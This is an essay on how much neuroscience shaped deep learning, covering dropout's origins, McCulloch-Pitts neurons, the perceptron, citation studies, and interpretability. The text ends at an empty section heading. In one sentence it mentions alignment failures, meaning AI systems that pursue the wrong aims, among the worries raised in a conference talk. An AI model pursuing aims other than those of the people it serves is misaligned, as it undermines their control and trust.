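# How much neuroscience shaped deep learning, and what that implies for interpretability

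## The claim that deep learning comes from neuroscience, and what is inferred from it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers build large networks of simple numerical units and adjust them, example by example, until they perform a task well. Image recognition, game-playing programs and chatbots rely on it. Much of its vocabulary comes from the study of the brain, including "neural" for the networks and often "neurons" for the units. Many researchers hold that the methods also came from neuroscience, the study of nervous systems. Others think the brain gave engineers only loose inspiration. Psychology, the study of behaviour and mind, complicates the argument because some writers count it as part of neuroscience and others do not.

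The history matters in practice because nobody fully understands how the largest networks work internally, and some researchers hope that people who study brains can help explain them.

### Neurons, units and training

A biological neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons, mostly on branches called dendrites. Some signals excite the cell and others inhibit it. When the neuron is excited enough, it fires. A short electrical pulse runs down a long fibre called the axon and releases molecules that act on the next cells. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, and it learns in large part by adjusting those connections.

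An artificial unit keeps very little of this. It takes some numbers as inputs and multiplies each by a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly that input counts. It adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero. For a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂, the whole calculation is

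output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.3. The sum is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and since it is positive the output is 0.7. With inputs of 1 and 3 the sum would be 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the output would be zero. The positive weight plays the part of an excitatory synapse and the negative weight that of an inhibitory one. (Most real units also add a constant to the sum.)

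Training a network means making small corrections to its weights over many examples. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 2 and 1 was 1.0, so the unit's output was 0.3 too low. A simple rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times the input on that weight. With a fraction of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06 and the second by 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03. The new weights are 0.56 and −0.27, the new output is 1.12 − 0.27 = 0.85, and the error falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The first weight changed more because its larger input gave it more effect on the output.

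A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. Its outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and "deep" learning means learning with many layers. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing. Depth also makes training harder, because a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the later layers. Engineers use a procedure called backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, to compute how much each weight contributed to the error.

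A unit in an artificial network is much simpler than a biological neuron. Biological neurons come in many types, and their signals vary in strength and frequency, not just between on and off. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the maggot stretches. A modern artificial network needs five to eight layers to imitate the complexity of one biological neuron.

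A language model is a network that processes text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed, and training on enormous quantities of text reduces this error. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which layers of a mechanism called attention combine information from different places in the text. Animals learn over seconds, hours and years. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a language model has only two time scales: long, expensive training, and then fast use, during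 which the weights don't change.

None of this explains how a trained network arrives at its answers. The two-weight unit above is easy to read, since its output goes up with the first input and down with the second, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and no person chose them. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its weights and its activations (the values that units or whole layers take on a given input). Researchers differ on how complete such an explanation should be. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now prefers work that it can test on present models, using measurable tasks linked to particular safety goals.

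### The dispute over the history

The strongest recent claim that AI comes from neuroscience came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, with about seventy researchers and program managers from neuroscience, AI, robotics and related fields. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a shorter paper with the same main title as the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience". They support this with a short history. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logical device in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt turned the model into a learning machine, the perceptron, in the 1950s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the stages in which the visual cortex processes an image. Kunihiko Fukushima, and later Yann LeCun, translated those stages into convolutional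 networks, which came to dominate image recognition. Zador and colleagues also trace attention in transformers to neuroscience.

They write that each advance was "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding", which somebody then engineered into an algorithm. This claim is stronger than saying that the brain encouraged engineers, and it is useful because a reader can test it. Each method should have a corresponding finding and some sign that the inventors used it.

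Zador and colleagues use this history to argue for a research program in which neuroscience supplies remedies for the weaknesses of current AI. They hold that AI copes badly with the physical world, does not learn continuously as animals do, and consumes too much energy and data. They also want the training and hardware needed to carry out the program. In the same paper they complain that engineers draw on neuroscience "at the level of loose metaphor rather than specific mechanism". They may think that earlier engineers did better, but the complaint fits poorly with their account of the history, in which every major advance applied a specific finding.

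The longer workshop report is somewhat more cautious, though all five of its authors also signed the shorter paper. Fellous and colleagues call nonlinear functions and convolution neurally inspired, and they write that attention mechanisms have "strong bases" in cortical pathways. But they describe the transformer's version of attention as rather abstract and "akin to" certain processes in the cortex, and they say that probabilistic computation has parallels in the brain. A strong basis could mean that one thing came from the other, while kinship and parallels may mean only that the two are alike. They also list ways in which current models depart from biology. Language models break their input into tokens, whereas natural processes are mostly continuous in space and time. Language models also multiply large, dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain keeps most of its activity sparse to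 save energy, and they make little use of feedback from later stages to earlier ones.

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), all then at the AI company DeepMind, made a milder case for neuroscience's influence in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They traced both deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to roots in neuroscience, then discussed newer techniques for memory and attention. But they concluded that neuroscience had rarely supplied a finished solution that engineers could rebuild in a machine. More often, it had raised questions about how animals learn and provided early clues about the mechanisms. They were much more interested in what the brain computes, and by what procedure, than in how its cells carry that procedure out.

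Hassabis and colleagues' conclusion depends partly on how they define neuroscience, which for them includes every field concerned with the brain and the behaviour it generates, including psychology. Under that definition, the origins of reinforcement learning count as neuroscience. But the research they cite for those origins is on animal learning, in experiments where an animal comes to respond to one signal because it has learned to associate it with another. Experimenters can do this work without observing neurons, so a reader who separates the two fields would credit much of this influence to psychology.

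Hassabis and colleagues describe a second use of neuroscience, which is easy to confuse with influence. In their view, a finding that the brain implements an algorithm engineers already had is support for the algorithm and a reason to keep working on it when its results disappoint. Such a finding may be valuable, but it cannot have helped anyone invent the algorithm.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the historical claims and reached a different conclusion, that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. This is compatible with McCulloch and Pitts having thought about nerve cells, and with Fukushima having read Hubel and Wiesel. The disagreement is about how specific an inspiration has to be before neuroscience gets credit for the resulting idea.

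A method can come from neuroscience that was wrong. McCulloch and Pitts are the clearest case of researchers who set out to describe the nervous system and ended up founding a line of AI. But the historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that their framework was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. So even if a method came from a theory of the brain, we may not be able to learn much about brains from it.

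### From a shared history to shared methods

Zador and colleagues draw a conclusion mainly about building AI. They argue that if neuroscience produced the earlier advances, it is a good place to look for the next ones. Other researchers have hoped that neuroscience can help explain existing AI.

Hassabis and colleagues called this idea "virtual brain analytics". They observed that AI systems often remain black boxes, and proposed that researchers study them with equivalents of three neuroscience techniques. In single-cell recording, a neuroscientist measures the activity of one neuron while an animal sees or does something; in a network, a researcher can read the activation of one unit on chosen inputs. Neuroimaging shows activity across large parts of a brain, and researchers can likewise condense the activations of a whole network into a picture. A lesion is damage to part of a brain, from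 which neuroscientists infer what that part did. In a network, a researcher can switch off a group of units and see what the network no longer does.

Some of this work had begun by 2017. Researchers had mapped which inputs made a given unit respond, and had generated artificial images that activated chosen units as strongly as possible. Hassabis and colleagues admitted that more complicated designs, such as networks with a separate external memory, remained difficult to characterise. But they thought AI researchers were in an enviable position because, unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they know every component of their system and can manipulate any of them.

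Hassabis and colleagues recommend the tools of neuroscience because networks are complex, opaque and easy to experiment on. Those reasons would hold even if the inventors of deep learning had known nothing about neuroscience, so the proposal does not depend on the history.

In March 2026 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar appeal directly to neuroscientists in a keynote at COSYNE, the Computational and Systems Neuroscience conference. COSYNE began in 2004 and draws more than 1,000 researchers a year. Zador founded it with the neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget. The host of Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), a podcast recording from the conference's twentieth anniversary, said the two still disagreed about how neuroscience and AI are related. COSYNE's announcement of the 2026 meeting lists both on the committee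 that selects the invited talks (COSYNE, 2025).

Olah spoke by video link and asked the organisers not to post the talk online. This summary relies on *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), which a neuroscientist in the audience wrote about a month later, partly from notes. Olah opened with a list of worries about AI, including failures of alignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong aims), authoritarian governments, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He told the audience that they had "two to three years" to influence AI's impact. He then answered the familiar criticism that language models are only prediction machines, arguing that beyond a certain point a system cannot get better at predicting text without some understanding of it. He answered another familiar criticism, that progress in AI is mere engineering, by saying that evolution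 also built brains by endless tinkering. The technical part covered patterns of activation inside language models that correspond to concepts, including emotions, and that researchers can turn up or down.

Throughout the talk, Olah asked the neuroscientists for help. The attendee summarizes his case as two reasons: both brains and language models have neurons, and language models are easier to study, so if scientists cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand the brain either.

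Brains and models both have neurons, which is a reason to think that a neuroscientist's skills might carry over. But this reason relies on the word "neuron", which means a living cell in a brain and a weighted sum in a model. Models are also easier to study than brains, which gives neuroscientists a motive to work on them, since what they learn might help them with brains. This greater ease does not show that neuroscientists would be any better at the work than other scientists. As the attendee reports them, neither reason depends on who invented deep learning or where the inventors got their ideas.

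The attendee accepted both points but still thought Olah had misjudged the audience. Ten years earlier, people might have gone into neuroscience to study either intelligence or the brain. Since then, many of those interested in intelligent systems have left for AI, where there is far more money, and those who stayed tend to care about animals and brains for their own sake. The attendee said they were more interested in the intelligence of worms than in superhuman intelligence. They also reported that the talk was not received particularly well. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted mocking images in the conference chat, which another attendee thought was in poor taste. This is one person's impression of a large hall, and the applause could have expressed hostility to Anthropic, to the talk of a deadline, or to the science.

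The appeal to history leaves open whether that history helps explain the models. Deep learning might have taken a great deal from neuroscience and since changed so much that knowledge of brains no longer applies to it. Or it might have taken little, and the laboratory methods could work anyway, because a lesion experiment needs only a system with removable parts. How much neuroscience shaped deep learning is therefore a separate question from whether that influence matters for understanding the models, and each needs its own evidence.

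## What counts as influence

People use "influence" for at least five different connections between brains and deep learning methods, and only some of them involve a method that drew on neuroscience.

### Five relations between a method and the brain

A design derives from a specific neuroscience finding if the inventor knew of the finding and would have designed some feature of the method differently had the finding been different. The standard candidate is the convolutional network, which Fukushima based on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex.

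Loose inspiration is a weaker kind of influence. Knowledge of brains leads someone to try a line of work, or suggests its general character, but no particular observation settles any detail. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes his early work this way. In Sana Labs' interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he never studied much neuroscience but always took inspiration from what he learned about how the brain works. He told Clark (2017), in *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, that without the brain's example the people who developed neural networks probably wouldn't have gone in that direction. If he is right, loose inspiration kept an unfashionable field alive, which it could do without putting any finding from neuroscience into the networks.

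Borrowed vocabulary is a biological name for something that may take nothing else from biology. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) uses "hidden unit", "feature detector" and "neuron" for the same object, and the choice of word doesn't affect any calculation.

A retrospective analogy is a resemblance to the brain that someone notices after a method has been invented. The resemblance may be real, but noticing it then could not have helped the inventor. Later writers can easily present it as the method's inspiration.

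Ideas also flow from AI to neuroscience, when an engineering method suggests a hypothesis about brains. *Machine learning for neuroscience* (Hinton, 2011) gives an example. Training one class of network requires a phase in which the network generates "fantasy" data without using its input. Hinton, following Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison, took this as a hint about the function of REM sleep, the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams.

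A method can have several of these relations to neuroscience at different times. Its inventor might start with a vague idea about brains, work out the design on statistical grounds, and later offer it to neuroscientists as a theory.

### Four tests

What the inventors wrote at the time is usually better evidence than what they or others remembered later. It isn't perfect evidence, since researchers write papers to persuade and may leave out a false start or an embarrassing source. If a paper never mentions the brain, the omission could just be convention. It means more if the researchers credit neuroscience for one idea in a paper but not for another.

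Dates can rule out influence, since a finding from 1995 cannot have shaped a method from 1985. But a finding from 1975 may or may not have shaped that method, so dates alone cannot establish influence.

A third test is to ask what the method would lack without the finding. If the equations and the reasons for them would be the same, the finding did not shape the design. It may still have shaped how the inventor arrived at the design, but that is a separate question and harder to answer, because nobody can rerun the history.

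Neuroscience's influence on a component that engineers have since abandoned still counts when assigning credit, but it cannot help anyone understand a present-day language model.

### Dropout

Dropout is a good test case because its inventors left an unusually full record and later writers have given it two different origins in neuroscience. It reduces overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. A large network can usually fit a small set of examples in many ways, most of which rely on units working in particular combinations. One unit may correct an error that another happens to make on the training examples, and the combination then fails on new data. Hinton and colleagues call these combinations co-adaptations. Dropout breaks them up by switching off each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) with a probability of one half,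 choosing at random again each time the network sees a training example.

After training, dropout leaves all the units on and halves their outgoing weights. Suppose a unit receives activations of 2 and 1 from two hidden units, through weights of 0.5 and 0.4. During training, each hidden unit is dropped half the time, so the sum is equally likely to be 1.4 (both present), 1.0 (only the first), 0.4 (only the second) or 0 (neither), and the average is 0.7. With the weights halved to 0.25 and 0.2, a single pass gives the same value, 0.25 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

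A network with n hidden units contains 2ⁿ smaller networks, one for each choice of units to keep, all sharing the same weights. Dropout trains a random sample of them, and the full network with its weights halved approximates the average of their predictions. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues cut this to about 130 with dropout and a cap on each unit's incoming weights, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. On ImageNet, a much harder test with photographs of a thousand kinds of object, dropout in one layer reduced the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

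Hassabis and colleagues write that dropout was motivated by the randomness of biological neurons, which "fire with Poisson-like statistics", meaning that their pulses come at random moments around some average rate. They cite a 2012 publication by Hinton and others, presumably the paper that introduced dropout. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter on how AI has moved away from the brain, also lists dropout among neuroscience-inspired principles, but gives its source as "synaptic failure". A synapse fails when a pulse arrives and the junction releases no signalling molecules. This is a poorer match for dropout than random firing is, because it silences one connection, whereas dropout removes a whole unit and all its outgoing connections.

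Neither phenomenon appears in the 2012 paper. Hinton and colleagues justify dropout as a way to reduce overfitting and co-adaptation and to gain the advantages of averaging many models. They compare it with bagging, which averages models trained on different random selections of the data. They mention biology in the main text only in the last paragraph, where they note an "intriguing similarity" to a theory of sexual reproduction that Christos Papadimitriou and others published in 2008. In that theory, sex breaks up large sets of genes that work only together, and so favours genes that work in many combinations. The omission of neurons' firing is informative because Hinton and colleagues do credit neuroscience in an appendix, where they compare one component of their image networks to cells in the visual cortex and describe another as a form of lateral inhibition, in which active neurons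 suppress their neighbours.

The analogy to sexual reproduction became more prominent in the later papers. Nitish Srivastava, one of the inventors, called it a motivation for the method in a master's thesis, *Improving Neural Networks with Dropout* (2013). Srivastava also traced the use of noise to denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to restore corrupted inputs. In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues kept the evolutionary motivation and added an analogy to conspiracies. They suggest that ten plots of five people each would probably cause more havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. Neither the thesis's introduction nor the 2014 paper's section on motivation mentions the firing of neurons.

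Noisy neurons do appear in Hinton's talks. In July 2012 he gave one titled *A computational principle that explains sex, the brain, and sparse coding*. The abstract of another 2012 talk, reprinted in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning*, describes a puzzle: neurons could communicate a precise number by the exact timing of a pulse, but those in the cortex appear to send pulses at random times. Hinton argued that a recent advance in machine learning showed why random pulses work better for the kind of processing the brain needs, so he was using machine learning to explain neurons. The abstract of Hinton and Dahl's talk on the method itself, *Dropout*, gives only the argument from co-adaptation.

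The fullest account of the origin is Hinton's August 2016 answer on Reddit, which *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016) reproduces. He recalled three moments of insight. The first came in about 2004, when Radford Neal, a statistician at Toronto, suggested to him that the brain might be big because it was learning a large ensemble of models. Hinton thought this wasteful, since each model would have to discover the same features, until he realised that the models could be different subsets of active neurons in one network. That idea, he wrote, "might explain why randomness in spiking was helpful". The second came soon afterwards, when he asked a teller at his bank why the staff kept changing. The teller didn't know, and Hinton guessed that it was because defrauding the bank would require cooperation between employees. He thought that randomly removing neurons would prevent conspiracies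 in the same way.

He tried the idea "rather sloppily" in 2004, found it no better than the usual practice of keeping weights small, and forgot about it. In 2011 he heard Papadimitriou speak about sex and co-adaptation, recognised the same abstract idea, and tried harder with his students.

Hinton's recollection partly supports Hassabis and colleagues, because a thought about brains did come first. But Neal's remark was a guess about why brains are large, and Hinton mentions random firing as something the new idea might explain. Hinton was writing twelve years after the event, though the 2012 paper includes thanks to Neal for helpful discussions and a citation of the theory of sex, which supports some of the details. On the dates alone, random firing could have influenced the idea, since neuroscientists had long known about it. The 2008 theory of sex could not have prompted the attempt in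 2004, but it could have prompted the successful one.

Dropout's design doesn't depend on any facts about neurons. In *The Dropout Learning Algorithm*, Baldi and Sadowski analyse it as a kind of averaging, with random on-off variables that can apply to units or connections. Some of its details also fit badly with random firing. Neurons in the cortex keep firing irregularly after an animal has learned a task, whereas dropout stops when training ends. The units that remain during training pass on exact numbers, and the dropout probability of one half came from experiments with networks.

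Dropout operates only during training, so a finished network contains no dropout for an interpretability researcher to find, but dropout can still affect what the units learn. When Hinton and colleagues inspected the first layer of a network trained with dropout on handwritten digits, they found units that responded to simple strokes, while those of an ordinary network were hard to interpret. How much dropout helps newer systems depends on how badly they overfit. Hinton and colleagues found it far less useful in convolutional layers, which have fewer separate weights. Language models that see most of their training text only once or a few times should also need it less.

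Dropout was therefore loosely inspired by a speculation about brains and later revived with the help of an idea from evolutionary biology. Hinton then offered it to neuroscientists as a possible explanation of random firing. He remained cautious, telling Clark in 2017 that it might be why neurons spike, "but we don't know". The record does not support the claim that he and his colleagues derived dropout from the way neurons fire.

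### Whether anyone can read a principle off neural data

Random firing was well known for decades, but the recordings alone did not lead anyone to dropout. Gershman's general explanation is that AI researchers who study brains usually want computational principles, which nobody can see simply by looking at measurements. Software can find patterns in the measurements, but a scientist still has to decide what kind of pattern it should look for and interpret the result. Both steps depend on theories the scientist already has.

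Gershman argues that those theories often came from outside biology. Claude Shannon's information theory inspired models of how neurons code signals efficiently. Statistical mechanics inspired models of memory, and statistical decision theory inspired models of how animals accumulate evidence before choosing. Even McCulloch and Pitts drew on Alan Turing's theory of computation when they modelled the neuron, according to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*.

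Random firing is one of Gershman's own examples. Researchers have proposed that it helps the brain escape solutions that are only locally best, sample from probability distributions, explore, or regularise (limit overfitting). Most of these proposals are based on engineering ideas. Recordings of irregular pulses don't show which proposal is right, so an engineer studying them would have had little reason to think of dropout unless they were already worried about overfitting.

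One reply is that biological inspiration will always be loose. Nobody can transfer every detail of a brain to a machine, and trying to would probably be a mistake, so a missing detail is no objection. Gershman agrees, but thinks this reply could make the notion of inspiration vacuous. If a slight resemblance is enough, almost any method invented by someone who knew about neurons will qualify. Even with a better definition, engineers would have to choose which details to transfer, and Gershman holds that they cannot do this without a computational framework.

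A design can leave out nearly everything about its source and still depend on the detail it keeps. Neuroscience counts as an influence on a design if a different finding would have changed it. If neuroscientists had found that cortical neurons fire at regular intervals, Hinton and colleagues could still have published the same argument for dropout in 2012. The lateral inhibition in their appendix is a less clear case. It divides each unit's activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of certain other units, so that units compete to be strongly active. Neuroscience may have suggested this competition, but the ordering that determines which units compete is arbitrary, and the researchers set the strength of the inhibition by trying values on held-out data.

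Calling a method "inspired by neuroscience" is informative if it means that a finding made some such difference, because that is false of some methods. If it means only that the inventor was thinking about brains, we learn very little about the method from it.

Gershman's argument also leaves room for neuroscience to contribute to AI. Scientists need a framework before they can interpret data, but the data can help them choose between several candidates. Like Hassabis and colleagues, Gershman values evidence that the brain uses an algorithm engineers have already proposed, and calls such a match convergence. This evidence is most useful when existing tests of AI systems don't distinguish well between the candidates. If an engineer consulted it before settling on a design, that would count as a real influence from neuroscience, even if every candidate came from mathematics.

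### Where neuroscience ends and psychology begins

The most workable way to separate neuroscience from psychology is by the kind of evidence. An idea comes from neuroscience if it rests on observations of nervous systems, such as recordings from cells or the effects of brain damage, and from psychology if it rests on how people and animals behave. By this rule, temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from reward, owes more to psychology than to neuroscience, since Gershman finds that it drew weakly on studies of animal learning and hardly at all on biology.

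A researcher's profession is a poor guide to whether an idea came from neuroscience. *Integrating Model Development* credits backpropagation and convolutional networks to psychologists and computer scientists working jointly, but they could still have used evidence from neuroscience. Hinton has a first degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in AI. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls a school friend telling him, in about 1965, that memories might be spread over the brain the way an image is spread over a hologram. He attributes the idea to "a psychologist called Lashley". Karl Lashley was a psychologist, but he damaged rats' brains and tested what they could still remember, so his evidence belongs to neuroscience. The theory of sexual reproduction that helped to revive dropout comes from neither psychology nor neuroscience.

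### What citation studies can and cannot show

Individual histories are slow to reconstruct and easy to pick selectively, so some researchers count citations across whole fields instead. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, to follow AI research from 1950. Early AI papers cited philosophy, geography and art strongly, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The paper also reports a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". This fits the view that AI has moved away from the study of minds, but it doesn't measure reliance on neuroscience. The prominence of geography and art is surprising, and may partly reflect how the database sorts papers into fields.

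An older citation count suggests that AI drew on the study of the mind. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) examines citations to and from the journal *Cognitive Science*. Computer science and AI journals cited *Cognitive Science* heavily, and it cited them less. Neuroscience had a considerably greater influence on the journal in 2004 than in 1988, so some neuroscience may have reached AI indirectly.

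Newer citation counts show large differences between branches of AI. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) covers natural language processing. In papers on machine learning for language, mathematics was the most cited field outside computer science, with 35% of such citations. Its share in machine translation papers was 32%. Psychology also stood out. An index of how widely citations spread across fields, where zero means they all go to one field, had fallen by 2010 to 0.14 for machine translation and 0.06 for machine learning for language, though the latter has recently begun to recover. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), citations to and from language processing still concentrate in linguistics, cognitive neuroscience, and experimental and cognitive psychology, while general AI and machine learning exchange citations mainly with control and systems engineering.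 The overall decline therefore does not mean that every branch of AI has stopped citing work on minds and brains.

Fontaine (2025) looked at influence in the opposite direction, from AI to neuroscience, in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*. Of 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020, 26,374 (about 3%) had AI-related keywords in the title or abstract. Since the 1990s the connection has been especially strong in research on neurodegenerative diseases. As Hinton pointed out in 2011, neuroscientists use machine learning both to analyse their data and as a source of ideas about how brains work. A keyword count includes both uses, so it cannot show how often AI gave neuroscientists a theory.

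Shares can mislead as well. If a field once made 100 citations, 10 of them to psychology, and now makes 1,000, 20 of them to psychology, then psychology's share has fallen from 10% to 2% even though the number of citations to it has doubled. Researchers also stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted, even though their methods still depend on it. A citation counts the same whether it acknowledges a debt, supports a passing comparison or merely fills out an introduction.

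The 2012 dropout paper shows how much a citation count can miss. One of its 19 references is on evolution and none is to a study of the brain, although Hinton and colleagues compare two components of their networks to the workings of the cortex. They cite Neal only for a book on Bayesian statistics, so counting citations would not reveal that his remark about the size of brains started Hinton thinking.

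## Artificial neurons and convolutional networks

Artificial neurons and convolutional networks show the influence of neuroscience more clearly than anything else in deep learning. The researchers who introduced them recorded which observations of nervous systems they used, and often acknowledged which ones they left out.

### The threshold unit of McCulloch and Pitts

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated networks of neurons as a form of logic. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* describes their work as a collaboration between a neuropsychiatrist, McCulloch, and a mathematician, Pitts.

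It opens with the physiology of the day. A neuron fires fully or not at all, and it fires only when excitation exceeds a threshold. Pulses that arrive at neighbouring synapses add up if they come within about a quarter of a millisecond of each other. More than half a millisecond then passes before the neuron sends its own pulse. From this McCulloch and Pitts took five assumptions:

- A neuron is either firing or silent.
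- It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are excited at nearly the same time.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
- One active inhibitory synapse is enough to keep the neuron silent.
- The wiring never changes.

Under these assumptions, a neuron acts as a logic gate. If a neuron has a threshold of two and two input neurons, A and B, what it computes depends only on how many synapses each input makes on it.

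| A | B | One synapse from each | Two synapses from each | Two from A, an inhibitory one from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | silent (1 of 2) | fires | fires |
| silent | fires | silent (1 of 2) | fires | silent |
| fires | fires | fires | fires | silent (blocked) |

The three output columns are "A and B", "A or B", and "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts used double synapses partly for the arithmetic and partly because nobody at the time knew of a case in which a single synapse had made a neuron fire. They proved that larger networks of such neurons can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not", provided the output is silent whenever all the inputs have been silent.

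McCulloch and Pitts applied their method to a real illusion. A cold object that touches the skin briefly feels hot, while longer contact feels only cold. In their network, the "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two time steps. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago.

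McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons did not fit all five assumptions. Inhibition might only raise the threshold, a neuron's recent activity changes how easily it fires, and animals learn. They dealt with this by proving that networks with these properties are equivalent to networks that fit the assumptions. For any network in which inhibition only raises the threshold, for example, there is another in which any inhibitory input prevents firing and which gives the same results, though perhaps later. Likewise, loops in which activity keeps circulating can replace synapses that change with experience. They insisted that the loops did not explain learning, which they regarded as "an enduring change which can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma".

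McCulloch and Pitts based this design on the finding that neurons fire all or nothing. This let them treat a neuron's firing as a true or false statement, which would not have worked with graded signals. But their paper cites only three works, all on logic, so counting its citations would show no influence from neuroscience.

Deep learning has dropped most of what McCulloch and Pitts took from physiology. Modern units give graded outputs, a negative weight lowers the sum without automatically blocking the output, and training changes the weights. Deep learning has kept the idea that a unit adds up signals from many others and responds nonlinearly to the total.

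### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In *The Perceptron* (1958), the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt argued that precisely wired logical networks could not be a good model of the brain, because they needed connections too specific and timing too exact for a biological system. He drew his alternative from brain theorists, above all the psychologist Donald Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had written a book on how the nervous system sorts sensations. On this view, the wiring at birth is largely random, activity makes lasting changes in the cells, and similar stimuli come to excite the same cells.

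The perceptron has a retina of sensory points, a set of association cells and a few response cells. Each association cell receives excitatory and inhibitory connections from randomly scattered points, and it fires if the sum of these inputs reaches its threshold. The response cells compete, and the winner suppresses association cells that do not feed it. Rosenblatt found it more plausible anatomically for each response cell to excite the cells that feed it, but he used suppression for most of his analysis because it "leads to a more readily analyzed system".

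The 1958 paper uses a different learning rule from the one textbooks now attach to the perceptron. Each association cell has a "value", which sets how strongly its pulses affect the response cells. In the simplest version, the experimenter forces the correct response during training, and every active association cell gains one unit of value per unit of time. In another version, active cells gain value and inactive ones lose it, so the total stays constant. This version did better in Rosenblatt's calculations, and he suggested that real cells might compete for metabolic materials. Value was the only quantity he invented, and he assumed it would correspond to something measurable in a cell, though he could not say what.

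The textbook rule changes the weights only after a mistake. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, attributes it to Rosenblatt and gives a short proof that it works. Suppose a response should be positive for one class of inputs and negative for the other. When an input from the positive class gives a sum of zero or less, the rule adds the input to the weights:

new weights = old weights + input

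When an input from the negative class gives a sum of zero or more, the rule subtracts the input from the weights. With weights of 0.2 and −0.5, the input (1, 1) gives a sum of −0.3. If that input belongs to the positive class, the rule adds it to the weights, which become 1.2 and 0.5, and the sum becomes 1.7.

Correcting one example can spoil another, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends. Novikoff's proof compares two rates of growth. To simplify it slightly, reverse the signs of the negative class, so that every sum should be positive, and start with all weights at zero. Assume that some ideal set of weights, scaled to length one, gives every example a sum of at least δ. Each correction then moves the weights at least δ further in the ideal direction, so after n corrections their length is at least nδ. But a correction happens only when the current sum is zero or negative, so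 it raises the squared length by no more than M, the squared length of the longest example. Therefore

n²δ² ≤ nM, and so n ≤ M/δ²

If M is 4 and δ is 0.5, the rule makes at most 16 corrections. This result holds only if a suitable set of weights exists. The proof uses only geometry and does not depend on any facts about neurons.

Rosenblatt nevertheless cared more about brains than about machines. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He wrote that his neuron descended directly from that of McCulloch and Pitts, and that he had started out looking for a mechanism behind Karl Lashley's findings on brain damage. Lashley had reported that memories are spread through the brain and that one region can stand in for another, which he called "equipotentiality". The 1958 paper supports Rosenblatt's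 recollection. It criticises earlier models for lacking equipotentiality, and points out that removing some association cells would slightly weaken all of a perceptron's memories without erasing any of them.

Distributed memory is therefore a documented contribution from neuroscience, and modern networks still have it. The learning rule is harder to attribute to neuroscience. Like Hebb, Rosenblatt wanted cells that change with activity, but he could not find out from neurophysiology how they change. He complained that the field had produced few relevant facts about how the brain stores information.

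### From the cat's visual cortex to the neocognitron

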